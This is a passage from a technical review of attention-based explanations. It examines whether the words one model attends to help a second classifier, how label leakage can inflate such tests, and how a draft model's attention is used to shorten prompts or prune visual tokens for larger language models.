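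A better control would adapt the idea behind EVAL-X. The experimenter would train the token-level network with the LSTM's weights shuffled across positions within each text, using a new shuffle on every pass through the data. The experimenter would then freeze the network and test it with the LSTM's original weights. Because the network would receive those weights only at test time, it could not have learned a code specific to the LSTM. If the original weights still gave a higher score than uniform weights, the gain would have to come from what the network had learned about the words themselves. If the gain disappeared, leakage would be a likely explanation for the original gain.

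The result would be easiest to interpret on short texts. In the long Diabetes summaries, shuffled weights would nearly always miss the few informative words. The network might then score badly because it had learned too little about those words, so a poor result would not establish leakage. Even a good result would not rule out the subtler encoding that Puli and colleagues describe, in which the context determines whether attention falls on "good" or "bad" in a review that contains both.

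Wiegreffe and Pinter ran neither control, and the later leakage studies described here tested selectors and explanations, not frozen attention weights. The closest evidence comes from Li and colleagues' image experiments, where copied attention helped the student even though the main teacher was trained without class labels. A comparable test on text would use frozen attention weights from a network trained on a different task.

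## The most-attended words passed to a second classifier

In selection transfer, the second classifier receives the first model's most-attended words without their weights. This test is stricter than the frozen-weight test in one respect, because the second classifier cannot get the answer from the exact values of the weights.

The choice of words can still reveal the label, as the weights do in combinatorial shortcuts. There are about seven quadrillion ways to pick ten words from a 179-word review, far more than are needed to encode a sentiment label with two values. Oosterhuis and colleagues give an example with two features, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a label that is their sum. Their selector shows only the first feature when both are 1, only the second when exactly one of them is 1, and nothing when both are 0. A predictor that has learned this rule is always right, although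 the selector hides 62.5% of the values. Someone who doesn't know the rule and sees that the first feature is 1 can only tell that the label is 1 or 2.

### Training a classifier on snippets

The two pairs of researchers from the 2019 exchange later worked together on a method of this kind in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain, Pinter and colleagues, 2020). They first train a version of BERT, the support model, on full texts. Each word's score is the attention it receives from the start-of-text marker in this model's second-to-last layer, averaged over the heads. They keep either the highest-scoring words or the unbroken span with the highest total score. A second BERT classifier learns the task from these snippets and labels new texts using only their snippets.

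The two models train separately, so the support model's training doesn't reward it for encoding information for the classifier in its choice of words. This removes one of the pressures that lead to such encoding in L2X.

The table gives F1 averaged over the labels when the snippet consists of the highest-scoring words. The gradient column shows results for words chosen using the support model's gradients, and the last column shows results for an earlier method that trains the selector and the classifier together. Evidence Inference contains abstracts of clinical trials, and the task in MultiRC is to judge whether an answer to a question about a passage is true.

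| Dataset | Share of words kept | Full text | Attention | Gradients | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 20% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| AgNews | 20% | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Evidence Inference | 10% | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Movies | 30% | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| MultiRC | 20% | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.64 |

With the attention-selected words, the second classifier came within 0.01 to 0.09 of the full-text score. Selecting words by attention gave higher scores than selecting them by gradients on every dataset except MultiRC. When the snippet had to be an unbroken span, gradients also gave slightly higher scores on Movies. Separate training gave steadier results. Over five random seeds, the score on SST ranged from 0.80 to 0.82 with attention and from 0.47 to 0.84 with joint training.

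These scores have no baseline, because Jain and colleagues did not train a classifier on random words or on the opening words of each text. A baseline matters most for Movies, whose reviews average 728 words, so a 30% snippet is more than 200 words long. Almost any 200 words of a film review may reveal the verdict. Jain and colleagues did test random snippets on human readers, who chose the right label for 84% of Movies reviews from a random unbroken passage and 92% from passages produced by the best version of the method. With scattered words, readers were right for 65% of reviews when the words were random and 87% when the method selected them.

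SST is a harder test of the selection because 20% of an average sentence is only about three words. A score of 0.81 from three words is unlikely to be luck, but we can't tell from Jain and colleagues' results how well randomly chosen words would have scored.

#### Other ways of choosing the words

In *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022) repeated the procedure on six review datasets with five ways of scoring words. Scaled attention multiplies each weight by the gradient of the output with respect to that weight. DeepLift compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a blank input, and integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. The table gives F1 scores out of 100 for four of the datasets.

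| Dataset | Share of words kept | Full text | Attention | Scaled attention | DeepLift | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 20% | 90.1 | 81.1 | 87.7 | 84.4 | 76.8 |
| IMDb | 2% | 91.1 | 80.4 | 87.9 | 87.2 | 59.7 |
| Yelp | 10% | 96.9 | 90.4 | 94.0 | 93.6 | 71.9 |
| Musical instruments | 20% | 71.5 | 62.1 | 69.8 | 69.7 | 48.6 |

Plain attention came third of the five methods on five datasets and fourth on the sixth. Scaled attention came first on all six. *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification* (2023) also found that scaled attention and DeepLift were the two best methods. On Yelp, its classifier scored 97.1 with the words DeepLift selected and 96.9 with the full text. Attention maps normally show the plain weights, which on these datasets were a good guide to the words a second classifier could use, but not the best one.

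Part of scaled attention's lead may come from leakage, because its gradient depends on the label the first model predicted. *Don't be fooled* (2023) proves that an explanation computed from the predicted class can leak that class and omit evidence against it. The proof doesn't show how often this happens, and nobody has measured how much it contributes to the scores above.

Selecting words by plain attention also worked poorly on unfamiliar text. When Chrysostomou and Aletras trained both models on SST sentences and tested them on IMDb reviews, the second classifier scored 52.6, close to guessing. After the same training, a classifier that read the full reviews scored 84.3, and one that received the words with the highest scaled attention scored 81.8. The IMDb reviews therefore contained usable words, but plain attention learned on short sentences mostly failed to select them.

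### A few words for a simple classifier

*The Explanation Game* (Treviso and Martins, 2020) uses a second model much simpler than BERT, because a stronger model might do well even with bad explanations. The paper treats an explanation as a message from an explainer to a "layperson", which in most of the experiments is a linear classifier that receives a few words in no particular order.

The first classifier is a recurrent network with attention, as in the 2019 exchange. Treviso and Martins measure how often the layperson gives the same label as this classifier, whether or not the label is correct:

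success rate = (1/N) Σₙ [L(mₙ) = C(xₙ)]

C(xₙ) is the classifier's label for text n, mₙ is the message and L(mₙ) is the layperson's label. The bracket equals 1 if the two labels match and 0 otherwise. The table gives success rates in percent. In the erasure method, the explainer blanks out the word with the largest attention weight, runs the classifier again and repeats.

| Words chosen by | SST, 5 words | IMDb, 10 words | AgNews, 10 words | Yelp, 10 words | SNLI, 4 words |
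|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 69.4 | 67.3 | 92.4 | 58.3 | 75.8 |
| Gradients | 79.4 | 86.3 | 96.5 | 70.5 | 76.7 |
| Erasure | 80.1 | 92.2 | 97.3 | 78.7 | 77.9 |
| Attention | 84.2 | 93.1 | 97.6 | 81.0 | 78.7 |

Attention ranked first on all five datasets. Its lead over erasure was small on most of them, as expected, because erasure also uses the attention weights. The random row, which Jain and colleagues' study lacks, shows on which datasets the choice of words matters. On IMDb, attention raised agreement by 26 points over random words, but on AgNews ten random words gave 92.4% agreement. On SNLI, the layperson also received the whole second sentence of each pair, which was enough for about 74% agreement without any message.

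On three datasets, the layperson was more accurate with the attended words than the same kind of classifier was with the full text. On Yelp, for example, accuracy was 70.2% with ten words and 68.8% with the full text. The selection may pass on context that the second model cannot process itself, as with the LSTM's weights in Wiegreffe and Pinter's diagnostic. A shorter text may also contain fewer distractions.

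Treviso and Martins also gave some of the messages to people. Annotators who saw the five most-attended words of an IMDb review, shown as a shuffled cloud, matched the classifier's label 89% of the time, compared with 74% for words chosen by gradients. The annotators had no training on these selections, so they could not have learned to associate otherwise uninformative words with labels. This is good evidence that attention in these sentiment classifiers often selects words that are obviously related to the label.

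### The teacher's words as a hint during training

In both methods so far, the second model needs a selection for every new text, and that selection can leak the label. *Evaluating Explanations* (Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) avoids this by withholding the selections at test time. A BERT teacher model labels IMDb reviews, and a student model learns to imitate those labels. During training, the student also receives the 10% of words that an explanation method ranks highest. At test time, it reads the whole review without highlighting, and its score is how often it agrees with the teacher.

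The student was trained on the highlighted words in two ways. Attention guidance adds a penalty when the student's attention differs from an even spread over those words. Multitask learning has the student predict both the label and the words the explanation highlights, and it also works for a student with no attention layer. Controls included random words and a deliberately trivial explanation, which highlighted the first tenth of a positive review and the second tenth of a negative one.

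The table shows percent agreement with the teacher. LIME fits a simple linear model to the teacher's outputs on altered copies of the text. Layer conductance measures how much influence passes through the neurons of a chosen layer.

| Highlighted words | BERT, guidance, 2,000 reviews | BERT, multitask, 8,000 | BiLSTM without attention, multitask, 4,000 | BiLSTM without attention, multitask, 8,000 | BiLSTM with attention, guidance, 2,000 |
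|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.6 | 94.9 | 71.1 | 85.1 | 82.1 |
| Random | 92.4 | 94.5 | 75.8 | 86.4 | 82.2 |
| Trivial | 88.3 | 93.8 | 77.4 | 85.7 | 72.4 |
| LIME | 92.6 | 95.0 | 77.1 | 87.1 | 83.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 93.6 | 95.2 | 78.8 | 87.3 | 85.5 |
| Layer conductance | 93.5 | 94.7 | 79.5 | 87.4 | 85.5 |
| Attention | 95.2 | 96.6 | 78.1 | 88.3 | 84.6 |

Attention had the best average rank in five of the seven combinations of student and training method. It came second for the BiLSTM without attention and third for the BiLSTM with guided attention. The gains for students of a different architecture are the most relevant to the claim that attention weights are not model-dependent. A BiLSTM with no attention layer learned more from the words a transformer attended to than from the labels alone.

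Some of that gain did not depend on which words the teacher attended to. With 4,000 reviews, attention raised this BiLSTM's agreement from 71.1% to 78.1%, but random words raised it to 75.8% and the trivial explanation to 77.4%. Pruthi and colleagues conclude that trivial explanations do not beat training without explanations. That holds for most of their students, but this one scored 6.3 points higher with the trivial explanation than with none, a difference they do not mark as significant. With 8,000 reviews, attention had a clearer advantage over both controls, beating random words by 1.9 points and the trivial explanation by 2.6.

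Highlighted words did not measurably help human students. Pruthi and colleagues divided 30 crowdworkers into three groups, showed them 40 reviews with highlighted words, and then asked them to guess the teacher's label on 20 reviews without highlighting. The workers were right 69% of the time after seeing attention-based words and 75% after seeing random ones. Individual scores varied so much that the difference was not statistically significant, and the teacher's labels are hard to learn to predict from 40 examples. The result neither supports nor undermines the ranking from the machine students.

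### Words that suffice and words the model relied on

A second classifier can predict the label from a selection that leaves out the word that the first model's decision depended on. In an invented example, the review is "A charming cast, but the plot is dull and the acting wooden", and the first model has the simple output layer σ(θ · c). Only three words get any attention weight, and each hidden state carries information only about its own word.

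| Word | Attention weight aᵢ | θ · hᵢ | Contribution to θ · c |
|---|---|---|---|
| charming | 0.2 | 4 | 0.8 |
| dull | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |
| wooden | 0.3 | −5 | −1.5 |

The contributions add up to −1.2, which gives a probability of about 0.23 for "positive", so the model labels the review negative. Deleting "wooden" increases the other weights to make up for the missing one, which raises the total to about 0.43 and changes the label to positive. Deleting "dull" leaves the label negative. The decision therefore depends on "wooden", although "dull" has the largest weight.

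An experimenter who passes on only the most-attended word gives the second classifier "dull". If "dull" appears mostly in negative reviews, the second classifier labels the review negative, which is correct and matches the first model. Passing on "wooden" would have produced the same score. Even the first model would classify the review correctly from "dull" alone, assigning "positive" a probability of 0.27. Accuracy and agreement don't show that the selection has dropped the decisive word, but a removal test would.

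Zhou and colleagues saw something similar when they trained selectors on their beer reviews with planted articles. Two kinds of selector, each trained jointly with a classifier, had to keep between 7% and 15% of the words. Every classifier was over 97% accurate. Nearly all the selectors found the articles almost perfectly, but one tended to pick the first few words of each review instead. Those words included enough articles to predict the label, so the classifier's accuracy didn't reveal that the selector had missed the rest.

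Real texts often contain several sets of words that a classifier could use. In Pruthi and colleagues' experiments, the words chosen by attention and by integrated gradients overlapped by only 24%, compared with 10% for a random choice. Both sets helped the BERT student. If different sets of words can be equally useful to a second model, we can't tell from their usefulness which set the first model used.

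Jain and colleagues call the snippets faithful explanations of the second classifier, which never received any other text. They write that only the words in the snippet contributed to the prediction. However, the support model read the full text before choosing those words, so a deleted word can still affect the second classifier's answer by changing which other words reach it. Jain and colleagues do not claim that the snippets explain the support model, and they acknowledge that their method cannot explain why that model selected a particular snippet.

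Chrysostomou and Aletras checked whether methods that scored well on removal tests also gave the second classifier the best words. Only four of their 36 rank correlations were statistically significant. With so few methods to rank, a correlation has to be almost perfect to reach significance, so this is weak evidence that the two kinds of score are unrelated. Still, a developer cannot assume that a method that does well on one test will do well on the other.

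### Adaptation by the second classifier

Retraining lets the second classifier adapt to whatever it receives. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, showed this with beer reviews labelled for their opinion of the aroma. They trained a selector to pick 10% of each review without regard to the label, then trained a classifier on those fragments. That classifier reached about 95% accuracy, while one trained on full reviews reached only about 58% on the same fragments.

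Liu and colleagues infer that the fragments contained little sentiment and that the first of these classifiers had learned to use meaningless patterns. But the 95% was measured on the training reviews, and the classifier did much worse on new ones, so it had largely memorised the fragments. Memorisation cannot explain the scores that Jain and colleagues report, because those were measured on new texts. The 58% is also hard to interpret, because a classifier trained on full reviews may handle fragments badly even when they contain useful words.

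A retrained classifier may therefore learn patterns in the selector's output, while an unchanged one receives input unlike its training data. An evaluator trained on random selections, as in EVAL-X, is a compromise, but none of the three main studies used one with attention. Such an evaluator would probably work better with the long snippets from Movies than with three words from SST, because three random words seldom reveal a sentence's sentiment.

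Testing the words on people as well is useful, as one result from Treviso and Martins shows. They trained an explainer together with a second classifier, called the layperson, banned common function words from the messages, and gave the explainer the original classifier's answer only some of the time. On SNLI, the layperson matched the original classifier on 93.5% of pairs using an average of 2.8 words, but people who received the same words matched it on only 58.0%. With the four most-attended words from the ordinary classifier, the machine matched it on 76.5% of pairs and people on 72.0%. The jointly trained messages worked far better for the model trained on them than for people, while the attended words were nearly as useful to people as to the machine.

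## One language model's attention used to shorten another's prompt

Selection transfer can shorten the prompt a language model has to process. Before a model writes the first word of its answer, it must process the whole prompt, a stage called prefill. A small draft model can read the prompt first and select the parts it attends to most, leaving less for the larger target model to process. Unlike the second classifiers, the target model receives no further training, so it cannot have learned a code from the draft model's choices.

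### Attention sinks

Raw attention weights are a poor guide to which parts of a prompt to keep, because in many language models much of the weight goes to attention sinks, which are tokens that receive high weight regardless of their relevance. The usual explanation is that the softmax makes each head's weights over the tokens so far sum to one, even when none of those tokens is relevant to what the head computes. The surplus weight changes the head's output least when it goes to a token that adds little to the weighted sum, and a token at the start of the text can serve this purpose throughout because every later token can attend to it.

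GPT-oss, a family of language models from OpenAI, relaxes this constraint. Each of its heads has a learned number b that takes part in the softmax without belonging to any token:

aᵢ = exp(eᵢ) / (exp(b) + Σⱼ exp(eⱼ))

If three tokens all have a score of 0 and b is 3, each gets a weight of about 0.04, and the remaining 0.87 goes to no token. An ordinary softmax would give each token 0.33.

Eldenk, Mohapatra and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Drift*, found the attention sink on the first token in Llama models and on the second in Qwen models. GPT-oss had no sink, which fits the softmax explanation. But a small drafting network attached to GPT-oss put a little weight on the formatting tokens that recur in every conversation, and Eldenk and colleagues suggest that repeated markers can also attract attention.

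In each family, the drafting network's attention matched that of the larger model it drafted for. The drafting networks take the larger model's internal states as input, so the match did not arise independently. It also weakened as drafting continued. Over eight drafted tokens, the Llama drafting network's attention weight on the sink fell from 46% to 8%, although the prompt stayed the same.

Comparing raw weights between models can therefore make heads that attend to the same informative word look different, and heads that attend to different ones look similar. Suppose each head gives 80% of its weight to a sink and 20% to one informative word. If two heads attend to the same word but have their sinks on different tokens, the JSD between them is 0.8 × ln 2, or about 0.555. If they share a sink but attend to different words, the JSD is 0.2 × ln 2, or about 0.139, which is a quarter as large.

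### From attention weights to a shorter prompt

Liu, Chen and Zhang (2025), in *Speculative Prefill*, turn a draft model's attention into a ranking that sinks affect much less. The draft model reads the whole prompt and then writes a few tokens of an answer, eight in the full version of the method. At each of these N steps, the software records how much weight every head in every layer gives to each token of the prompt. The score of token i is

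sᵢ = (1/N) Σₙ maxₗₕ aᵢ(n, l, h)

where aᵢ(n, l, h) is the weight on token i at step n in layer l and head h. The maximum runs over all layers and heads, and the average runs over the steps.

The software then smooths the scores by averaging each one with its neighbours, cuts the prompt into chunks of equal length and averages the scores within each chunk. The target model receives the highest-scoring chunks in their original order, along with each token's original position number. Liu and colleagues found the position numbers essential for tasks such as retrieval and counting.

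Taking the maximum over heads can give a very different ranking from taking the average. Suppose one of LLaMA-3.2-3B's 672 heads gives a weight of 0.9 to a name that the question is about and the others give it zero weight, while all 672 give a comma 0.005. The name's average weight is about 0.0013, which ranks it below the comma at 0.005. Its maximum is 0.9, which ranks it far above the comma. But taking the maximum also lets any single head promote a token, including a head that attends to the same position in every text.

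Sinks have little effect on which chunks are kept, because this scheme uses only the ranking of the chunks. If a 10,000-token prompt is cut into chunks of 32 tokens, keeping 10% leaves about 31 chunks. A sink on the first token takes up one of them, however much weight it draws. Attention also tends to favour tokens near the end of the prompt. Liu and colleagues have the draft model write extra tokens to reduce both biases.

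### Results within one model family

Liu and colleagues used a Llama model with 8 billion parameters as the draft and Llama models with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters as targets. The table shows the 70-billion model's scores on RULER, a set of artificial tasks whose prompts can be any length. The shortened prompts contain 10% of the original tokens.

| Task | 4,000 tokens, full | 4,000 tokens, shortened | 32,000 tokens, full | 32,000 tokens, shortened |
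|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding planted facts | 100.0 | 99.7 | 99.6 | 99.7 |
| Following a chain of variables | 100.0 | 89.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Answering questions | 76.9 | 75.2 | 69.8 | 72.6 |
| Aggregation | 99.7 | 77.9 | 96.9 | 70.0 |

Only the aggregation scores fell at every length. One of these tasks asks for the most common words in the prompt, and the answer depends on nearly all of the text. Keeping one token in ten would lose some of that information even if the draft and target models attended to the same tokens. The drop on chains of variables at 4,000 tokens probably has a similar cause, since Liu and colleagues point out that the target received only about 400 tokens and may have missed an essential step.

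The tests also covered realistic long prompts from a collection called LongBench. Both target models kept most of their quality with 10% of the tokens when they answered questions about documents or learned a task from examples in the prompt. Summaries got worse as fewer tokens were kept. On code completion, the 70-billion-parameter model did better with some of the tokens missing, perhaps because the discarded text had been a distraction. The larger target model generally lost less quality from shortening. Short prompts, such as maths problems and general-knowledge questions, could be shortened less because they contain little redundant text.

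A simpler method might have chosen equally useful passages and scored as well, so Liu and colleagues built two retrieval baselines for the 70-billion-parameter model. Both split the prompt into sentences and use a separate embedding model to keep those most similar to a query. Selecting text by the draft model's attention gave better results on most tasks for the same share of tokens, so attention seems to capture more than similarity to the query.

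But the baselines also have weaknesses. One uses the last sentence of the prompt as its query, so it fails if the question comes earlier. The other uses the question supplied with the dataset but orders the sentences by relevance, which can scramble a document. Liu and colleagues did not test randomly chosen chunks.

*Draft-based Approximate Inference for LLMs* (Galim, Ewer and colleagues, 2025) compared speculative prefill with several purpose-built methods on LongBench. Each method cut the prompt to 1,024 tokens. The draft models had 0.5 billion parameters for Qwen and 1 billion for Llama. The paper's own variant, SpecPC, gives more influence to attention from the end of the prompt and ignores the first few layers.

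| Method | Basis for choosing text | Qwen2.5 target | Llama 70B target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | none | 47.78 | 49.99 |
| LLMLingua-2 | trained token scores that ignore the question | 30.90 | 33.63 |
| CPC | similarity between each sentence and the question | 40.91 | 41.97 |
| R2C | attention in a model trained for the purpose | 39.88 | 43.29 |
| Speculative prefill | the draft model's attention | 42.70 | 48.37 |
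| SpecPC | the draft model's attention | 43.66 | 48.44 |

CPC is the closest of these to ordinary retrieval. Speculative prefill beat it by 6.4 points with the Llama target but by only 1.8 with the Qwen target. With Qwen, CPC scored slightly higher than speculative prefill on questions about several documents (40.62 against 39.32), and R2C scored higher on questions about a single document (50.49 against 45.94). Attention from a draft model not trained for this purpose therefore works well for choosing text, but its advantage over similarity search depends on the models and the task.

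### A draft model from another family

In all of these tests, the draft and target models came from the same family. Such models often share a tokenizer and much of their training data, and developers sometimes train the small model on the large one's outputs. Their attention could be similar for these reasons. *Cross-Family Speculative Prefill* (Upasani, Raju and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of models from different families, using Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek.

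Model families split text into tokens differently, so Upasani and colleagues convert the selected chunks back into text, mark the gaps and let the target model tokenise the result. They also number the positions consecutively. They report that this numbering hardly affected accuracy, although Liu and colleagues had found it essential to keep the original position numbers.

Upasani and colleagues conclude that attention-based estimates of importance transfer reliably between model families, and that shortened prompts largely keep 90% to 100% of the full-prompt score. Much of their evidence comes from LongBench v2, a test on long documents with four options per question, so guessing would score 25%. Guessing would also score 25% on Code Debug, in which the model must find which of four functions in a large program contains a planted error. The last column of the table shows how much of the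 target model's margin over guessing remained after shortening.

| Test and target | Draft model | Tokens kept | Score | Share of full-prompt score | Share of margin over guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongBench v2, Llama-8B | none | 100% | 31.2% | 100% | 100% |
| LongBench v2, Llama-8B | Llama-1B | 25% | 29.4% | 94% | 71% |
| LongBench v2, Llama-8B | Qwen-1.7B | 25% | 29.6% | 95% | 74% |
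| LongBench v2, DeepSeek-R1 | none | 100% | 58.3% | 100% | 100% |
| LongBench v2, DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen-4B | 6% | 53.3% | 91% | 85% |
| LongBench v2, DeepSeek-R1 | Llama-8B | 6% | 54.1% | 93% | 87% |
| LongBench v2, DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen-1.7B | 6% | 47.9% | 82% | 69% |
| Code Debug, DeepSeek-V3.1 | none | 100% | 67.51% | 100% | 100% |
| Code Debug, DeepSeek-V3.1 | Llama-8B | 20% | 64.72% | 96% | 93% |
| Code Debug, DeepSeek-V3.1 | Llama-8B | 15% | 59.13% | 88% | 80% |

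The results for Llama-8B are weak evidence for transfer. A target model that guessed without reading the prompt would have scored 80% as high as Llama-8B did with full prompts. LongBench v2 has about 500 questions, so the difference between the Llama and Qwen drafts was one correct answer. The two drafts could have made equally good selections, or the target model could be barely able to do the task with any selection. Qwen3-8B was no better as a target, scoring 29.2% with full prompts, 31.8% with a Qwen draft and 28.4% with a Llama draft.

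DeepSeek-R1 is a better test because its full-prompt score is well above chance. With only 6% of the tokens, it kept about 85% of its margin over chance with either of the two larger draft models, one from the Llama family and one from Qwen. No DeepSeek draft was tested because DeepSeek-R1 has no small model in its family that this method could use.

The smallest draft model did clearly worse than the others, scoring 46.9% when it kept 10% of the tokens and 47.9% when it kept 6%. Upasani and colleagues attribute this to its context limit of 32,000 tokens, since the prompts averaged 248,000. This is plausible, but the model was also less than half the size of the next smallest, and the experiment does not separate the effect of size from that of context length.

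The full-prompt baseline may also understate how well DeepSeek-R1 would do with the complete documents, which would make the shortened prompts look better by comparison. Upasani and colleagues give the model's context limit as 128,000 tokens, so it cannot have processed every full prompt whole.

Scores were steadier on the original LongBench. Llama-8B scored 55.31 with full prompts and 54.29 when a Qwen draft model shortened them. Qwen3-8B scored 57.34 with full prompts and 55.98 when a Llama draft model shortened them. However, the draft models had to discard only about half of each prompt, keeping 45% of the tokens on average.

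#### Planted facts and missing baselines

On RULER, shortening 128,000-token prompts to 16,000 tokens appeared to raise DeepSeek-V3's score from 80% to 89.67% with a Qwen draft model and 93.36% with a Llama draft model. But Upasani and colleagues could run the full prompts on their hardware only by compressing the cache, the model's stored record of earlier tokens, which they acknowledge can discard distant information. On one retrieval task, the full-prompt score was 32.2%. The gain is therefore partly due to cache compression lowering the full-prompt scores, and these figures don't show how much of it came from removing distracting text.

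Upasani and colleagues did not test random selection, but chance is an unlikely explanation for the target's scores on shortened prompts in the three tasks with a single planted fact. If 12.5% of the chunks were chosen at random, the target would receive the planted fact only about one time in eight. It scored 100% on all three tasks, whichever draft chose the chunks.

Searching for words from the question might also find such facts, but Upasani and colleagues did not test retrieval either, so their experiments don't show whether attention from a model in another family works better than a keyword search. Liu and colleagues compared attention with retrieval, and Galim and colleagues compared it with CPC, but both mainly used pairs of models from the same family.

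The choice of draft mattered on harder retrieval tasks. In two tasks with several similar keys, the target scored 83.4% and 76.4% with the Qwen draft but 99.6% and 96.8% with the Llama draft. Upasani and colleagues describe the differences between drafts as modest, which does not fit a gap of 20 points. The Llama draft had twice as many parameters, so size rather than family could explain the gap.

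The method's limits are clearest on Code Debug. When prompts were cut to 15% of their tokens, DeepSeek-V3.1 lost more than eight points, and DeepSeek-R1 fell from 74.37% to 62.44%. In their appendix, Upasani and colleagues suggest that finding an error can depend on details scattered across a program, so removing code that attracts little attention may remove the context that reveals the error. They call their method structure-dependent and propose keeping whole functions or following the dependencies between pieces of code.

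#### Regions instead of words

These experiments do not test whether two models attend to the same words. Upasani and colleagues smooth the scores over 13 tokens and then select chunks of 32 tokens, or 128 for code. Even the smaller chunk can contain a whole sentence. In a story that says "Sandra travelled to the garden", one model could put its weight on "Sandra" and another on "garden", but both would select the same chunk, and the target would answer equally well.

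Keeping the words around a fact helps when shortening prompts, because the target model needs them to make sense of the fact. It also makes transfer easier than with single words. The three-word selections from SST sentences were a much stricter test in this respect.

Upasani and colleagues suggest that names, numbers and key instructions attract attention consistently in different models. Their experiments do not measure this, because they do not compare the draft model's attention with the target model's. The target can answer from a region the draft selected even if its own attention would have favoured a different region with the same information.

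### Comparing attention in the draft and target models

Galim and colleagues compared the two models' scores, using Qwen models with 1.5 and 14 billion parameters on RULER prompts of 32,000 tokens. The scores were strongly correlated, and the correlation increased with the size of the draft model. However, the comparison used only five prompts per task and models from the same family. An attention sink in the same place in both models could also raise the correlation, even if their scores for the informative tokens did not match.

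The paper supports the comparison with a theorem that, under certain conditions, two attention layers that produce similar outputs from the same token vectors must also have similar attention weights. The theorem assumes that attention falls on few tokens and that the token vectors are distinct enough for different small mixtures to give different sums. BiLSTM hidden states can violate the second assumption because neighbouring positions carry much of the same information. The theorem is therefore compatible with Jain and Wallace's finding that very different weights can give the same prediction.

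The theorem also gives no guarantee for complete models, because a draft and a target have different token vectors and different numbers of layers. They also apply different learned matrices to those vectors before adding them up, so two layers can produce equal outputs from unequal attention weights. The measured correlation is therefore better evidence of similar attention than the theorem is.

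#### Matching individual heads

A maximum over all heads cannot show which heads agree. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *STS*, match each head in the target model with a head in the draft model. They run both models on 100 samples of Wikipedia text and, for each head, list the k positions with the most weight. The partner of target head t is the draft head d with the largest overlap:

partner(t) = argmax_d |Topₖ(t) ∩ Topₖ(d)|

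The target model has more heads than the draft model, so one draft head can match several target heads. Matching by overlap also avoids relying on the heads' numbering, which is arbitrary.

STS keeps the whole prompt in memory. Each head in the target model attends only to the tokens that the paired head in the draft model ranks highest, so different heads can use different parts of the prompt. A token that one head ignores also remains available for later steps. In speculative prefill, every layer and head of the target model must use the same selected tokens.

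Yu and colleagues used a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to guide Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and report scores within 0.5% of full attention on tests of knowledge, mathematics and reasoning. Their method found a random passkey hidden in 10,000 tokens more than 98% of the time, with each head using only 256 tokens. On long documents, it lost less accuracy than two methods that estimate importance inside the target model. Yu and colleagues paired the heads using Wikipedia text, and the pairs were also useful on other tasks, which is evidence that the pairing is not specific to one kind of text.

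However, two heads can overlap simply because both attend to positions that they select in most texts, regardless of content. If k is 64 and both heads attend to the first token and the 50 most recent ones, they share 51 positions before either has selected anything for its content. The algorithm also picks the best match from many draft heads, which raises the overlap further. Counting only positions that a head does not select in most texts would better measure whether the two heads select the same content.

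Yu and colleagues conclude, partly from a comparison across layers, that small and large models share the same basic pattern of attention. The target's first two layers need almost all of their attention weights, while its middle layers can lose 85% to 95% of theirs, and the draft-based selection follows this curve closely. But the curve only measures how many weights each layer can lose, so it doesn't identify the tokens each layer needs. The passkey result is more relevant to the claim, because the heads have to include a particular token. Yu and colleagues tested only Llama models, so they did not try matching heads between model families.

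### Combining attention from different layers

Models that process both images and text allow selections by a small model to be compared with selections by the target model itself, a comparison missing from speculative prefill. These models pass image patches, called visual tokens, to a language model along with the question. In *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*, Zhao, Han and colleagues (2024) used InternVL2 models with 2 and 26 billion parameters. They ranked the visual tokens by the attention each token received from the question and the generated answer, summed over heads and layers.

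The table shows how much of the 26-billion-parameter model's full score remained, averaged over three tests, when the model kept an average of 9% of the visual tokens.

| Attention used for the ranking | Share of full score kept |
|---|---|
| Target model, all layers | 94.44% |
| Target model, one layer | 48.37% |
| Small model, all layers | 92.64% |
| Small model, 70% of layers | 91.40% |
| Small model, 50% of layers | 80.31% |
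| Small model, 30% of layers | 56.15% |
| Small model, 10% of layers | 51.92% |

The small model's combined attention was almost as useful to the target as the target's own combined attention, and far more useful than attention from a single layer of the target. An experimenter who compared only single layers might have concluded that neither model's attention falls on many of the important patches. The way an experimenter combines heads and layers can therefore reverse the conclusion.

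The results also depend on which words the attention comes from. In locating a described object, ranking patches by attention from the last token of the question scored 13.63, while using attention from the generated answer scored 83.51. On general questions about images, attention from the whole question scored 72.25 and attention from the answer scored 63.47. Zhao and colleagues got the best average result by combining the two.

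Zhao and colleagues used small models that contained different language models, so their result is relevant to transfer between families. With guides built on Qwen2, InternLM2 and Phi3, the target kept 93.44%, 92.64% and 91.73% of its score. However, these guides all belonged to the InternVL2 series, so they were less independent than a Llama draft and a DeepSeek target. In some of the paper's examples, the small model kept the relevant part of the image but gave the wrong answer, so in those cases, at least, it did more than select evidence for its own answer.

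The test is more lenient than giving the target only the selected patches. At this setting, the target starts processing all the visual tokens, then discards 95% of them at the second of its 48 layers. By then, some information from the discarded patches may already have reached other tokens.

#### Contrary results

Other studies of image pruning report more problems with attention from text. *Beyond Text-Visual Attention* (2024) concludes that this attention is not an ideal guide, and its method uses visual cues instead. With 94.4% of the visual tokens removed, LLaVA-1.5-7B kept 91.5% of its original performance across ten tasks. *Attention Debiasing for Token Pruning in Vision Language Models* (2025) attributes poor selections to attention sinks and a bias towards recent tokens. Correcting for these biases improved six existing pruning methods, so using raw weights caused at least part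 of the problem.

Takezoe, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LearnPruner*, found nearly the reverse of *Beyond Text-Visual Attention*. In the vision encoder, the network that first processes the image, attention sinks drew attention away from informative objects, while text-to-image attention in the language model's middle layers was a good guide for pruning. *When Text Matters* (2026) also found that text guidance works best at a suitable depth, but it used the vision encoder's attention for an earlier round of pruning.

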